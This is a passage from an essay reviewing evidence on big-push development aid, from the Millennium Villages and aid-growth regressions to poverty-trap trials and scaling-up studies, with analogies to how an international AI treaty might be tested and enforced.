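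Bed-net use among young children rose by 39 points, but this result needs caution. As a check, the team treated some of the distant comparison villages, all in one district, as if they had had a project, and compared them with distant villages in the other district. This comparison showed an apparent effect of 36 points, although neither group had a project. Bed nets were evidently spreading at very different speeds in different places, for reasons unrelated to the Millennium Villages.

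Incomes rose as well, by about $141 per person over four and a half years, while spending was about $395 per person, much of it on health and schools. Barnett, Masset and colleagues (2018), in *Impact Evaluation of the SADA Millennium Villages Project in Northern Ghana*, found that villagers seem to have regarded the extra income as temporary. They put some of it into chickens and goats, and some may have gone towards funerals that families had been postponing for years. Incomes grew at the same rate for richer and poorer households, and the evaluators found no sign that anyone had escaped a poverty trap.

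Masset and colleagues also used the Ghana project to test the claim that a package is cheaper than its parts. They estimated that the package cost about $10 million, and that producing the same results separately would have cost $4 million to $5 million. An extra year of schooling, for instance, cost $655 through the package, compared with $5 to $91 in other programmes. This comparison is rough, because the cheaper programmes often worked in ideal conditions and some did not count all their costs. Still, the estimate for separate programmes would have to be at least twice as high for the package to break even.

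### Why the two evaluations disagree

The evaluations reach opposite main conclusions, but many of their estimates are compatible. The table gives each study's estimate of the project's effect, with a 95% range in brackets. The Ghana ranges are calculated from the standard errors that Masset and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Mitchell and colleagues, ten sites, ten years | Masset and colleagues, one site, under five years |
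| --- | --- | --- |
| People in consumption poverty, points | 0 (−4 to 4) | +1 (−6 to 8) |
| Underweight young children, points | −2 (−5 to 1) | −1 (−5 to 4) |
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | −23 (−40 to −6) | +4 (−36 to 45) |
| Young children with malaria, points | −15 (−19 to −10) | −6 (−14 to 3) |
| Births with a skilled attendant, points | +22 (16 to 27) | +27 (18 to 36) |
| Households or people with improved toilets, points | +21 (16 to 26) | +30 (24 to 37) |

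Neither study found an effect on consumption poverty or underweight, and both found large effects on births and toilets. The Ghana range for child deaths is so wide that it includes almost all of the ten-site range, so the apparent conflict between the two results may not be real. The Ghana study had too few births to rule out that the project saved children there.

Gelman and colleagues make this objection in general terms, writing that Masset and colleagues treated statistically insignificant results as if they were zero. They add that one site is weak evidence of the average effect when effects vary a lot between sites. Five years may also be too short to show the full effect, since staff spent the first two or three building clinics and hiring people. The Ghana analysis averaged the effect over all the years after the start, so it would understate an effect that was still growing at the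 end.

The four researchers who wrote this reconciliation had also written the ten-site evaluation. Sachs had led the project, and Sonia Sachs had overseen its health work. They disclose these ties and concede that leaving out a control group was a shortcoming. Their statistical criticism of the Ghana study is sound regardless of these ties, but their defence of the project's results is less persuasive. They cite a fall in Barnett and colleagues' index of multidimensional poverty, which combines several kinds of deprivation. *Impact of the SADA-Northern Ghana Millennium Village Project on multidimensional poverty* (Masset and García Hombrados, 2019) traced that fall largely to the index's sensitivity to a few indicators.

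Gelman and colleagues also argue that the project did not test the big push, because Sachs's 2004 theory was about whole countries and no village project can build a national railway or port. In their view, the project tested the more modest idea that a poor rural area could run many programmes at once at low cost, and showed that this was possible.

They are right about the national theory, which remains untested. But the project had promised more than feasibility. Clemens and Demombynes quote a claim in a 2007 document that Sauri would be free of extreme poverty within five years and would then keep growing by itself. The evidence is against this claim about villages.

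Supporters of a comprehensive AI treaty could make the same defence if a pilot among a few willing states failed, as it would in case B of the ten-state example. A successful pilot would not show that the other states would join. Anyone who proposes a pilot should therefore write down beforehand which results would count against the treaty.

### Aid and economic growth

One way to study whole countries is to ask whether those that received more aid grew faster. Burnside and Dollar, two World Bank economists, published the most influential answer in 2000. They estimated an equation of the form

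growth = α + β·aid + γ·policy + δ·(aid × policy) + other factors,

where "policy" is a score for low inflation, small budget deficits and openness to trade. In this equation, one more unit of aid changes growth by β + δ·policy. They found that δ was positive, so that aid helped countries with good policies and did little for the rest. Donors liked this result because it told them where to send the money.

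Burnside and Dollar's finding did not hold up when Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2004), in *New data, new doubts*, extended the data by four years, to 1997, and filled in figures missing for the earlier period. A later re-test, *Aid, Policies, and Growth: Why So Much Confusion*, also overturned the finding, using revised data for the same countries and years. In a longer sample, from 1962 to 2013, it found weak evidence in favour of Burnside and Dollar, but in the years after the Cold War aid sometimes seemed to reduce growth whatever a country's policies.

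Reverse causation is a large part of the problem. Donors often send more money to countries in trouble, so aid can be correlated with slow growth even when it helps, much as people who take medicine are sicker than people who don't. Economists try to get round this with an instrument, which is something that changes how much aid a country gets but doesn't affect its growth in any other way. Clemens, Radelet and colleagues (2004), in *Counting Chickens When They Hatch*, examined the instruments in the best-known studies and found that most of their power to predict aid came from population, since small countries tend to get more aid for their size. But population could affect growth in many other ways, such as through the size of a country's home market.

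Timing is the other difficulty. A new road may raise output within a few years, a vaccination campaign may take decades, and food sent after an earthquake may never raise it. Yet most studies had compared all aid with growth in the same few years. Clemens and colleagues reran the three most influential studies with simple changes. They compared growth with earlier aid, looked at changes within each country, and counted only aid that could plausibly work quickly. All three studies then linked more aid to faster growth. When aid rose by 1% of a country's GDP, growth per person rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points within several years. The effect shrank as aid increased and was negative in some countries.

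Later researchers looked for better instruments and still disagreed. Galiani, Knack and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Aid on Growth*, studied 35 countries whose incomes rose past a threshold that donors use. Aid as a share of national income then fell by 59% on average, and the estimates imply that aid worth 1% of national income had been adding about 0.35 percentage points to yearly growth. However, countries may cross such a threshold after unusually fast growth, and might have slowed down even without the fall in aid. Dreher and Langlotz (2015), in *Aid and growth. New evidence using an excludable instrument*, used the fact that donor governments made up of many parties tend to have larger aid budgets, which means more aid for the countries they regularly support. Across 96 countries, they found that aid had no significant effect on growth.

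Even a perfect method might not settle the matter, because most aid is too small to show up in growth figures. According to the Center for Global Development, aid to middle-income countries was worth less than a quarter of 1% of their income in 2021. On Galiani and colleagues' fairly generous estimate, ending all of it would lower growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, far less than growth normally varies from year to year. The same essay reports that health aid plausibly saves millions of lives a year, a benefit that could barely show up in a growth regression.

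### Smallpox and HIV

The best evidence for large coordinated action comes from campaigns against single diseases. When the World Health Organization stepped up its smallpox campaign in 1967, an estimated 10 to 15 million people caught the disease each year and about 2 million died. The last naturally acquired case was in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost roughly $300 million. The Soviet Union and the United States both supported it during the Cold War.

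Smallpox eradication worked, but the number of lives it saved is less certain. Nobody is known to have died of smallpox since 1978, when a laboratory accident in England killed one woman. But the figure of 2 million deaths a year in 1967 is an estimate, since governments reported only about 130,000 cases that year. Multiplying 2 million by the 45 years from 1980 to 2025 gives 90 million lives saved, which assumes that the disease would have kept killing at the same rate. Many countries had already eliminated it on their own, so the true figure could be much lower, though it would still be very large.

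Smallpox was an unusually easy target. It infected only humans, it caused an unmistakable rash, and a single dose of a vaccine that survived tropical heat protected people for years. Even so, the organisers had to change their plan to vaccinate at least 80% of the population everywhere. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a team led by the American doctor William Foege ran short of vaccine, so it traced each case and vaccinated the people around it instead. The outbreaks stopped although fewer than half the people in the region had been vaccinated. The campaign then adopted the method elsewhere, so it had both planners and searchers, in Easterly's terms.

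George W. Bush launched the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) in 2003. It has spent more than $100 billion, much of it on drugs that keep people with HIV alive. The US State Department credits it with saving about 25 million lives. That number comes from models that estimate how many people would have died without the programme, so it depends on what other donors and African governments would have done instead.

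A smaller estimate comes from *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid and colleagues, 2012), which used household surveys in which families reported deaths. The surveys covered 1.5 million adults, of whom about 60,000 had died. In 2003, adult death rates were almost the same in nine countries where PEPFAR concentrated its work and 18 African countries where it did not, at 8.3 and 8.5 per 1,000. By 2008, the rates had fallen to 4.1 and 6.9. After adjusting for other differences, Bendavid and colleagues found that the odds of dying were 16% lower in the nine countries, which amounts to roughly 740,000 deaths avoided in five years. The countries were not chosen at random, and the uncertainty range nearly reaches zero. But within Tanzania and Rwanda, death rates also fell further in the districts where the programme was most active, which makes the result hard to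 explain by national differences alone.

In January 2025 the US government paused its foreign aid, and by March it had cancelled 83% of the contracts, according to the Center for Global Development. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) lost most of its programmes. It had funded or managed $34 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, about half of all American foreign assistance (Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava, 2026). Kellogg Insight's *Foreign Aid at a Crossroads* (2026) reports that worldwide aid fell more sharply in 2025 than in any other year on record. HIV treatment was partly exempt from the US cuts, but many clinics still lost staff and supplies.

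The largest estimates of deaths from the cuts to American aid are forecasts. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet, used data from 133 countries to estimate that USAID's work had prevented about 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. They then projected that the cuts could cause 14 million additional deaths by 2030. The first step compares countries that received more American money with those that received less, so it has the same problems as the growth regressions. The second assumes that nobody replaces the lost funding. UNAIDS, the UN's HIV agency, projected 4 million additional AIDS deaths by 2029 if American-supported HIV services collapsed completely.

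Counting the actual deaths will take longer. Many of the countries that lost aid do not register most deaths, so researchers rely on household surveys conducted every few years. USAID was the main funder of those surveys, and the cuts interrupted them. Economic data arrive sooner but are weak evidence about deaths. The Center for Global Development considers the American cuts fairly insignificant for sub-Saharan Africa's economy as a whole, which grew by an estimated 4.1% in 2025. In time the cuts may provide better evidence than the models, because politics in Washington determined their timing, whereas donors usually adjust aid to conditions in recipient countries.

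### What the health campaigns suggest about the scope of an AI agreement

Banerjee attributes the success against smallpox to the project being well defined, with a known remedy and measurable results. PEPFAR's treatment programme also fits this description. But such patterns are easy to find when looking only at successes, so the failures need to be examined too.

The World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign, which ran from 1955 to 1969, also had a narrow goal, countable results and a remedy, the insecticide DDT. It freed several countries from malaria but failed worldwide, partly because mosquitoes became resistant. PEPFAR offers a closer comparison because it used a second approach to the same disease, with the same aim. Besides paying for drugs, it spent about $1.4 billion up to 2013 on encouraging abstinence and faithfulness, which nobody had shown to prevent HIV on a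 large scale. Lo and colleagues (2016) compared sexual behaviour in 22 African countries and found no sign that the money had changed it.

The Millennium Villages fit this pattern too. The project did well at supplying things with a known use, such as toilets and midwives, and poorly at ending poverty, for which it had no proven method. So a known remedy seems to matter more than a narrow goal. The remedy also has to keep working after its target adapts, as the malaria campaign showed.

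By this standard, a treaty that required developers to make advanced AI systems safe would have a serious weakness, because nobody yet has a reliable method for doing so and a treaty would not supply one. An agreement to keep AI systems from launching nuclear weapons looks more like the smallpox campaign, because governments already know how to comply, by leaving the decision to people. Compliance would be harder to check, however, because launch procedures are easier to hide than a smallpox rash.

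The worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would have to cover every country, but it would forbid only one kind of activity. If everyone obeyed, nobody would build the systems they fear. Supporters can therefore fairly cite smallpox eradication as a global campaign with a single aim. However, developers would adapt to whatever rule they faced, as mosquitoes adapt to insecticides, and they would do so deliberately.

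A halt to advanced AI development would also have to survive every change of government in every country able to break it, until researchers found a way to make the technology safe. In this respect it is more like HIV treatment, which works only as long as patients keep taking the drugs, than smallpox vaccination, which countries could stop once the disease was gone. In 2025, a new government in one country put much of that HIV treatment at risk within weeks.

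## Randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes

Much of the argument over the Millennium Villages was about whether the comparison villages had been similar to begin with. Researchers can avoid that argument by choosing at random who gets a programme. Since 2007 they have done this with several programmes based on the same idea as Sachs's big push, but aimed at single households rather than whole villages.

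### What random assignment does

A household has two possible outcomes, such as its income with a programme, Y(1), and its income without it, Y(0). The programme's effect on that household is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both. Researchers see Y(1) for participants and Y(0) for everyone else, and the gap between the two averages mixes two things:

gap = average effect on participants + (participants' average Y(0) − non-participants' average Y(0))

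The part in brackets is selection bias, the difference between the two groups that would exist even without the programme. Suppose a programme raises income by $10 a month, but the people who sign up would have earned $15 more than their neighbours anyway. A simple comparison shows a gap of $25. If a lottery decides who gets in, the two groups have the same Y(0) on average, so the part in brackets is zero apart from chance and the gap is about $10. A lottery also balances, on average, traits that nobody has measured, such as motivation, which is why it is better than matching villages on climate and wealth.

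Chance can still put more of the better-off households in one group. Statisticians allow for this with a margin of error. Halving that margin requires about four times as many households.

People can also turn a programme down. Those who accept may differ from those who refuse, so researchers usually compare everyone who won the lottery with everyone who lost. If half the winners accept and the winners as a whole gain $10 on average, the participants gain about $20 on average, provided the offer had no effect on those who refused.

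### A big push for one household

BRAC, a large Bangladeshi development organisation, designed the graduation programme for the poorest people in a village. A household gets an animal or another productive asset, training in how to use it, and food or cash for some months so that it does not have to eat or sell the asset. Staff visit regularly, and the household usually also gets a savings account and health advice. BRAC hoped that the combination would succeed where any single part would fail.

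*A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) tested the package on 10,495 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. Different organisations ran it in each country. In most places villagers ranked their neighbours by wealth, staff checked the poorest households, and a lottery or a computer chose among them.

When the programme ended after about two years, the households that had won a place were doing better than those that had not on all ten of the trial's summary measures. A year later they were still ahead on eight, all except physical health and women's say in household decisions. Their consumption per person was about 5% higher at the end, and the gain had not shrunk a year later. Somebody had gone a whole day without eating in 14% of these households, compared with 17% of the others.

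The package cost about as much as a household normally consumed in a year. The table gives the cost in dollars adjusted for local prices, and the benefits as a percentage of that cost. A discount rate reduces the value of later benefits, so a higher rate is less favourable to a programme whose costs all come at the start.

| Country | Cost per household | Benefits, 5% discount rate | Benefits, 10% discount rate |
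| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | $1,455 | 433% | 211% |
| Ethiopia | $4,157 | 260% | 124% |
| Pakistan | $5,962 | 179% | 88% |
| Peru | $5,742 | 146% | 69% |
| Ghana | $5,408 | 133% | 63% |
| Honduras | $3,090 | −198% | −84% |

Five of the six programmes were worth their cost at the lower rate, but only two at the higher one. In Honduras, most households had chosen chickens, and many of the birds died of disease. Honduras's negative figures come from an apparent shortfall in consumption in the third year. The calculation treats both this shortfall and the other countries' gains as permanent, so the benefits depend heavily on how long the gains really lasted.

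These trials show that researchers can test a package of support as a whole, which the Millennium Villages Project had not set out to do. They do not show that every part of the package was necessary. Later trials that tested the parts separately have had mixed results, according to Karlan and colleagues. In Ghana, goats without the other support had no lasting effect. Elsewhere, a programme with strong psychological and social support but no lump sum of cash did about as well as the full package.

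### How long the gains lasted

*Long-term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program* (Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma, 2020) followed the 978 Indian households for ten years. In the comparison group, consumption per person rose from $1.35 to $2.90 a day. Households that had won the lottery consumed about $0.60 more per person per day than the comparison group after both seven and ten years. Only 52% of the winners had accepted a place, partly because of a rumour that the organisers wanted to convert people to Christianity. The gain to participants was therefore probably about twice as large.

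Keeping livestock accounted for only part of the families' gains. By the third year they had started small businesses, and by the tenth much of their advantage came from money sent home by relatives who had moved away for work. The programme may have helped families pay for longer and more distant journeys.

In Ethiopia, participants consumed 18% more than the comparison group in year three but only 9% more in year seven, according to *The Fading Treatment Effects of a Multi-Faceted Asset-Transfer Program in Ethiopia* (Barker, Karlan and colleagues, 2023), which followed up 925 households. In standard deviations, a measure of how much households normally differ, the gain fell from 0.25 to 0.17, or by about 9% a year. Banerjee and colleagues had calculated that the Ethiopian programme would just recover its cost if the gain shrank by 10.3% a year, so it was probably still worth the money,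 but only narrowly.

The effect shrank because the comparison group caught up, while participants kept what they had gained. For the theory of poverty traps, this reason matters more than the shrinkage itself, because participants should have slid back towards where they started if the push had been too small to get them over a threshold. Between years three and seven, the comparison group's wealth grew about five times as much as the participants' did. The share of comparison households in which everyone had enough to eat every day rose from 34% before the programme to 83%. Barker and colleagues conclude that the programme sped up an improvement that was already coming.

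The Indian results are harder to interpret. A poverty trap would produce a lasting gap between the two groups, but the comparison group was not stuck, since its consumption more than doubled. Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma say that their findings fit both an escape from a trap and a lasting benefit without one. The six-country study had suggested calling the second possibility a "poverty flat", where a household that gets a bit richer stays at that level but doesn't keep getting richer.

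### A threshold at the price of a cow

The most direct evidence for a poverty trap comes from BRAC's programme in Bangladesh. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) uses 11 years of data on about 6,000 very poor households. BRAC started the programme in 20 randomly chosen areas in 2007 and in another 20 later. Participants could choose among several assets, and 91% chose a cow.

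Let K be the value of a household's productive assets. In the simplest version of the model, its assets in the next period are

φ(K) = s·A·f(K) + (1 − δ)·K,

where A·f(K) is what the household earns with its assets, s is the share it saves, and δ is the share of its assets that wears out or dies. A poverty threshold is a value of K at which φ(K) = K and the slope of φ is greater than 1. With a slope of 1.5, a household $10 above the threshold will be $15 above it in the next period, while one that starts $10 below will be $15 below. Small differences grow, and the two households end up in different places.

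Balboni and colleagues compared the assets of 3,292 participating households just after they received a cow with their assets four years later. They found a threshold at $504, slightly more than the $488 value of a typical cow. Households that started below it lost about 14% of their assets on average, while those above it gained about 16%. The gap between the two groups was wider after 11 years. The $16 difference between the threshold and the value of a cow was roughly the price of a plough, a cart or a shed, so Balboni and colleagues suggest that a cow is profitable only if its owner also has the equipment to go with it.

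The lottery randomized which areas got cows, but households' existing assets, such as carts, were not random, so the people above the threshold might have been better farmers or lived in better places. Balboni and colleagues checked this in the areas without the programme, where households with slightly more assets did not go on to do better. The threshold also remained after they controlled for education and other measured traits.

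Karlan and colleagues accept that the programme greatly raised assets, income and consumption on average, but they dispute the threshold. They drew the same curve for the six countries and for another BRAC programme in Bangladesh, and none of the curves crossed from shrinking to growing assets as starting wealth increased. Whatever their starting wealth, households on average grew richer in Peru and the other Bangladeshi programme, and lost some of their assets in Ghana and India.

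They also think the original threshold results partly from how assets were converted to logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, and 8.4% of households reported owning nothing after four years, so Balboni and colleagues added 1,000 taka (about $54) to every household's assets. The amount added determines how heavily the worst losses count in the average. When a household falls from 10,000 taka to nothing, its logarithm falls by 2.4 if 1,000 is added, by 0.7 if 10,000 is added, and by 9.2 if 1 is added. Adding 1,000 produces a threshold. With 10,000, or with no logarithms at all, households seem to gain on average at every starting level, and with 1 they seem to lose at every level.

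Geography is the other difficulty. Balboni and colleagues valued each cow at the local price, and in nearly half the sample the cow alone was worth more than the threshold. Among 1,549 households that reported owning nothing beforehand, 769 were above the threshold and 780 below it purely because of where they lived, so owning a cart cannot explain the difference. Areas with expensive cows tended to have more electricity, more education and less river erosion, and poor households there accumulated assets faster even without the programme. Once Karlan and colleagues allowed for local cow prices, most of the long-run advantage of starting above the threshold disappeared.

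Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026), in *Why do people stay poor? A research agenda for poverty traps*, reply that a curve averaged over very different households can hide a trap or show one where none exists. They prefer to test for a sudden jump in the chance of growing richer as starting wealth rises, because this test does not depend on logarithms. In the Bangladeshi data, this test shows a jump in both the cheap-cow and the expensive-cow areas. Karlan and colleagues also got that result when they divided households into ten equal groups, but not when they used equal bands of wealth. They found no lasting divergence at the points where the jumps occurred. Balboni and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Edward Jee, who fitted an economic model to 27 experiments and found signs of traps in about half of them, affecting only some of the poor.

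The case for a single threshold near the price of a cow now looks weak, although Karlan and colleagues accept that some households may still be trapped. Even on the original estimates, escaping the trap would not have made anyone rich. David McKenzie notes in the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally* that households above the threshold were heading for about $800 of assets, and those below it for about $410. He suspects that these women are poor far more because they live in remote villages and have little schooling than because they lack a cart.

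So a big package can work even if the trap theory is false, and this matters to donors with limited budgets. A donor who brings people up to $450 has largely wasted the money if there is a threshold at $504, but without a threshold, smaller grants to more people might do as much good. Likewise, a comprehensive AI treaty that worked would not prove that a partial one would have failed. Whether a partial treaty would fail depends on whether the danger behaves like case B of the ten-state example, where restraint by seven states achieves nothing and restraint by eight succeeds, or like case A, where every state's restraint helps.

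### Microcredit

Trials have also lowered expectations of microcredit, a favourite of the other side. Grameen Bank, Easterly's example of a searcher, made its name with these very small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Borrowers mostly repaid and came back for more, and in 2006 the bank and its founder, Muhammad Yunus, won the Nobel Peace Prize. Supporters said the loans lifted people out of poverty.

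In 2015 researchers published six randomized trials of microcredit, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. In these trials, microcredit did not do what its supporters had claimed. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the loans sometimes led people to expand their businesses, but profits rose much less, and household consumption did not change over one to three years.

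The trials gave weaker evidence about how loans affected the people who took them. In the Indian trial, a lender opened branches in 52 randomly chosen neighbourhoods out of 104 in Hyderabad. Many people did not want a loan and others could already get one elsewhere, so the share of households with a microloan was only about 8 percentage points higher where the lender opened. If each extra borrower had gained $12 a month, the average household would have gained about $1, which a survey could easily miss. Balboni and colleagues note that microcredit seems to work better for people who already have a business.

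Even well-known trials are disputed over how they were carried out. Critics re-analysed the Moroccan data, which both sides could use, and questioned whether the original results were sound. In *Verifying the internal validity of a flagship RCT*, Crépon, Devoto and colleagues (2019) answered that the critics' own figures supported the original analysis.

Easterly had praised searchers because their customers tell them what works. Grameen's customers told it that they wanted loans, but this didn't show whether loans reduce poverty. An organisation can be small, adaptable and popular and still be wrong about its effects, so searchers need to test their ideas as much as planners do.

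### What an average leaves out

Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright set out the best-known objections in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018). A trial estimates an average effect, and very different patterns can produce the same average. The average gain is $100 if every household gains $100, but also if half gain $300 and the other half lose $100. The trial alone cannot show which happened, because nobody can observe the same household both with and without the programme.

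A few unusual cases can also change an average substantially. In one comparison among participants in the Bangladeshi trial, which was not the trial's main result, those above the supposed threshold seemed to have gained about 9,800 taka more in land than those below it. When Karlan and colleagues removed three households whose land had risen by millions of taka, the estimate fell to about 3,500 taka and was no longer distinguishable from chance.

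Researchers can partly answer this by reporting effects for different groups and checking whether a few cases drive the result. In the six-country trial, Banerjee and colleagues found that assets rose at every level of wealth they examined, but more than ten times as much near the top of the range as near the bottom. This makes it less likely that the package ruined the poorest participants, though it doesn't rule out losses for some of them. The average is also often what a government needs if it must offer everyone the same programme and mainly cares about the total benefit.

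Deaton and Cartwright's other main objection is that a programme needs the right conditions to work, and a trial in one place does not show which conditions mattered. NYU DRI's *Our Research*, an index of work from a New York University institute, describes a trial in South India of a package like BRAC's that had no lasting effect on consumption, income or assets. Participants earned more from their new livelihood but gave up paid work to do it. The good results from West Bengal would not have predicted this outcome.

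In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), the economist Eva Vivalt measured how common such surprises are, using results from 635 papers on 20 kinds of programme. For a typical programme and outcome, earlier results would correctly predict whether the next study found a benefit or a harm only about six times in ten, little better than chance. Some of the variation in results comes from differences in how organisations designed and ran the programmes, so researchers can reduce the uncertainty by studying those differences.

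The usual remedy is to repeat a trial in several places, as Banerjee and colleagues did. They found gains in most countries, but on almost every measure the size of the effect varied between countries by more than chance could explain. A government considering a graduation programme therefore has good reason to expect some benefit, but can be much less confident about how large it will be.

Lant Pritchett, a development economist, thinks trials draw attention to the wrong things, because countries have escaped mass poverty through economic growth, which a charity can't randomly assign to half of its clients. *Alleviating Global Poverty* (2018) treats the graduation programme as about the best that direct help can do, and calculates that a person from a poor country would gain about 40 times as much from being allowed to work in a rich country such as the United States as from the programme.

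The long-run trials give Pritchett some support. In India, the comparison group's consumption rose by $1.55 a day over ten years without the programme, more than twice what the programme added, although some of the rise came from children growing old enough to earn. *Cost-Effectiveness is Not Enough*, an essay from the Center for Global Development, searched a registry of completed trials in poorer countries and found that only about a third measured anything directly tied to growth. The search looked for words such as "income" and "employment", so even those trials mostly concern particular people and firms rather than national economies.

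Banerjee and Duflo have replied that economists do not know how to produce growth on demand. The disagreements over aid and growth in the previous section support their claim. A modest benefit a government can reliably deliver may be worth more than a huge one nobody knows how to produce. This argument supports using trials to choose among programmes that can be tried on some people and not others, but it gives no reason to think that the most important choices are of that kind.

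### When there is only one world

A worldwide AI treaty can't be tested in a randomized trial, and a rule for a handful of companies is not much easier to test. Suppose a regulator could randomly assign a safety rule to three of six leading AI companies. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if the rule had no effect, the three companies with it could all turn out safer than the three without it by luck one time in 20. Any less clear-cut result would be very weak evidence.

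More countries would not solve the problem either, because a trial also requires that treating one group does not affect the other. In Ghana, Honduras and Peru, Banerjee and colleagues checked this by choosing villages at random as well as households, and found no sign that the programme had affected neighbours enough to distort the results. AI developers in different countries compete far more directly than Ghanaian villagers do. For example, two countries might each be on course to train ten dangerous models. If one adopts a ban and four of its projects move to the other, the first trains six and the second trains 14. The ban has not reduced the total, but a comparison between the two countries would suggest that it had prevented eight models.

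Trials are more useful for the parts of an agreement that involve many separate sites or people, such as data-centre inspections. BRAC's staggered start is a good model for these. An inspectorate that cannot begin everywhere at once can choose its first sites by lottery and compare them with the sites that start later.

The comparison lasts only until the late sites join. A World Bank blog reports that by the seventh year in Bangladesh, 49% of the comparison group had received BRAC's programme, partly because the early results were so good. Researchers then had to use weaker methods to study the long-run effects. An inspectorate that extended a promising method to every data centre after a year would have the same problem, just as developers were learning to get round the method.

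## Studies of scaling up and of what governments can carry out

Charities and universities run many of the trials that lead governments to act, often with hand-picked staff and with researchers nearby. When a government takes over a programme, it must rely on its own payroll, its own inspectors and officials who may dislike the reform. A large plan like Sachs's relies on all of these from the first day. Both a big push and the expansion of a carefully tested pilot can therefore fail if government organisations are weak.

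### The same contract under two managers

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for schools to hire teachers on fixed-term contracts. Most Kenyan teachers were civil servants with secure jobs. They earned about $261 a month and were absent about a quarter of the time. Contract teachers cost much less, and a school could let them go for poor work. In an earlier trial that a charity ran in western Kenya, pupils with contract teachers had learned considerably more.

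Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether the government could get the same result. They randomly divided 192 state schools into three groups of 64. The Ministry of Education managed a contract teacher in each school in the first group, the Kenyan branch of the charity World Vision did so in the second, and the third group got no contract teachers. Both offered the same 17-month contracts, starting in June 2010.

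| | World Vision | Government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in test scores, standard deviations | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Months with a contract teacher in post, out of 17 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Teachers whose school had a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Average delay in paying salaries, months | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Teachers who felt the union represented them | 15% | 38% |

A gain of 0.18 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. The government's effect of 0.02 standard deviations was indistinguishable from zero.

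These estimates depend on an adjustment for how pupils were doing beforehand. Without it, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12 standard deviations, too close to tell apart. But the government's schools happened to start about 0.14 ahead of the schools without contract teachers, so finishing 0.12 ahead was no progress. Bold and colleagues looked for signs that someone had tampered with the random assignment and found none. The adjustment is reasonable, but even with it, the gap between the two managers is only borderline significant in one of their main analyses.

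The government's recruits had more education than World Vision's, so poor hiring probably wasn't the reason. Late pay is a more likely one, because pupils gained less where teachers waited longer for their salaries. Politics may have mattered more than late pay. In October 2010, long before the trial produced results, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union sued and later called a national strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent.

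That deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those working for the government could easily have expected similar treatment. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about a bad review. Pupils of government-managed teachers gained about 0.3 standard deviations less if their teacher had been in contact with the union, while World Vision's teachers showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap between the government's results and World Vision's to the political backlash. This estimate is tentative because contact with the union was not randomly assigned.

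The Kenyan government may still be able to run such a scheme. The trial also varied the contracts, and scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations in the government schools that combined higher pay, central hiring and training for the parents' committees that supervised the teacher. Only four schools were assigned that combination, so the figure is very uncertain. Still, the national programme left out the training, which was slow and expensive. Kenya has also run a successful national deworming campaign, although handing out tablets doesn't threaten anyone's job.

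### A loan that often went to the wrong people

Every autumn, landless families in northern Bangladesh run short of work and food in the weeks before the main harvest. Some send a man to earn money elsewhere for two or three months, but others cannot afford the bus fare. In 2008 researchers offered families about $12 for the journey, as a loan or a grant. The share of households that sent a migrant rose from 36% to 58%, according to VoxDev's *The path to scale*, and people in the families that benefited ate 550 to 700 more calories a day. In a second trial, in 2014, migration rose by 25 percentage points in villages where few families got an offer and by 40 where most did.

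The charity Evidence Action expanded the scheme under the name No Lean Season. In 2017 a local lender took it to villages with about 158,000 eligible households. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023), in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, report that migration in the original districts rose by only 4 percentage points that year, which could have been due to chance, and by 12 points in 2018. In neighbouring districts that had not been part of the pilots, the 2018 loans had no effect.

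Crowding, with too many migrants competing for the same jobs, is an unlikely explanation. To check for it, the researchers had left single villages without loans in the middle of areas that had them. These villages sent slightly more migrants than other villages without loans.

Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues blame the lender's practice of judging loan officers by the number of loans they made. Suppose a village has 100 eligible households. In any year, 35 of them will send a migrant with or without a loan, 25 will send one only with a loan, and 40 will never send one. An officer has 25 loans to give out, and the easiest customers are people who already plan to travel. If they get all the loans, the village still sends only 35 migrants. If the loans go to the 25 households that need them, it sends 60. Every borrower migrates in both cases, and the lender's records are the same.

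According to the lender's records for 2018, about 41% of eligible households took a loan and migrated, the same share as in the 2008 pilot. The programme looked as successful as the pilot until evaluators compared its villages with randomly chosen villages that had no loans. Only just over half of the households surveyed in the loan villages remembered being offered a loan, and families with a history of migration were more likely to remember an offer. The researchers estimate that loan officers put nearly twice as much effort into reaching people who would have migrated anyway as into reaching those who needed the money. However, recall is an imperfect measure of the officers' effort, because people who were already planning a trip are more likely to remember a loan offer.

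The contrast between pilot and expansion may also be slightly overstated. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, counted two trials with strong results and two with no significant rise in migration. One of the latter two came before the expansion, so not all the small trials had succeeded.

Evidence Action closed No Lean Season in 2019. In *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, it attributed the decision to the disappointing 2017 trial and the loss of its local partner. It had ended that partnership over allegations of bribery, which an outside investigation could not confirm. Finding and training a new partner might have taken two years. The charity decided before the 2018 results were in, and it did not claim that travel loans never work. It deserves some credit for paying for a trial that could embarrass it and for stopping its fundraising when the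 result was bad.

### Why published effects are often too large

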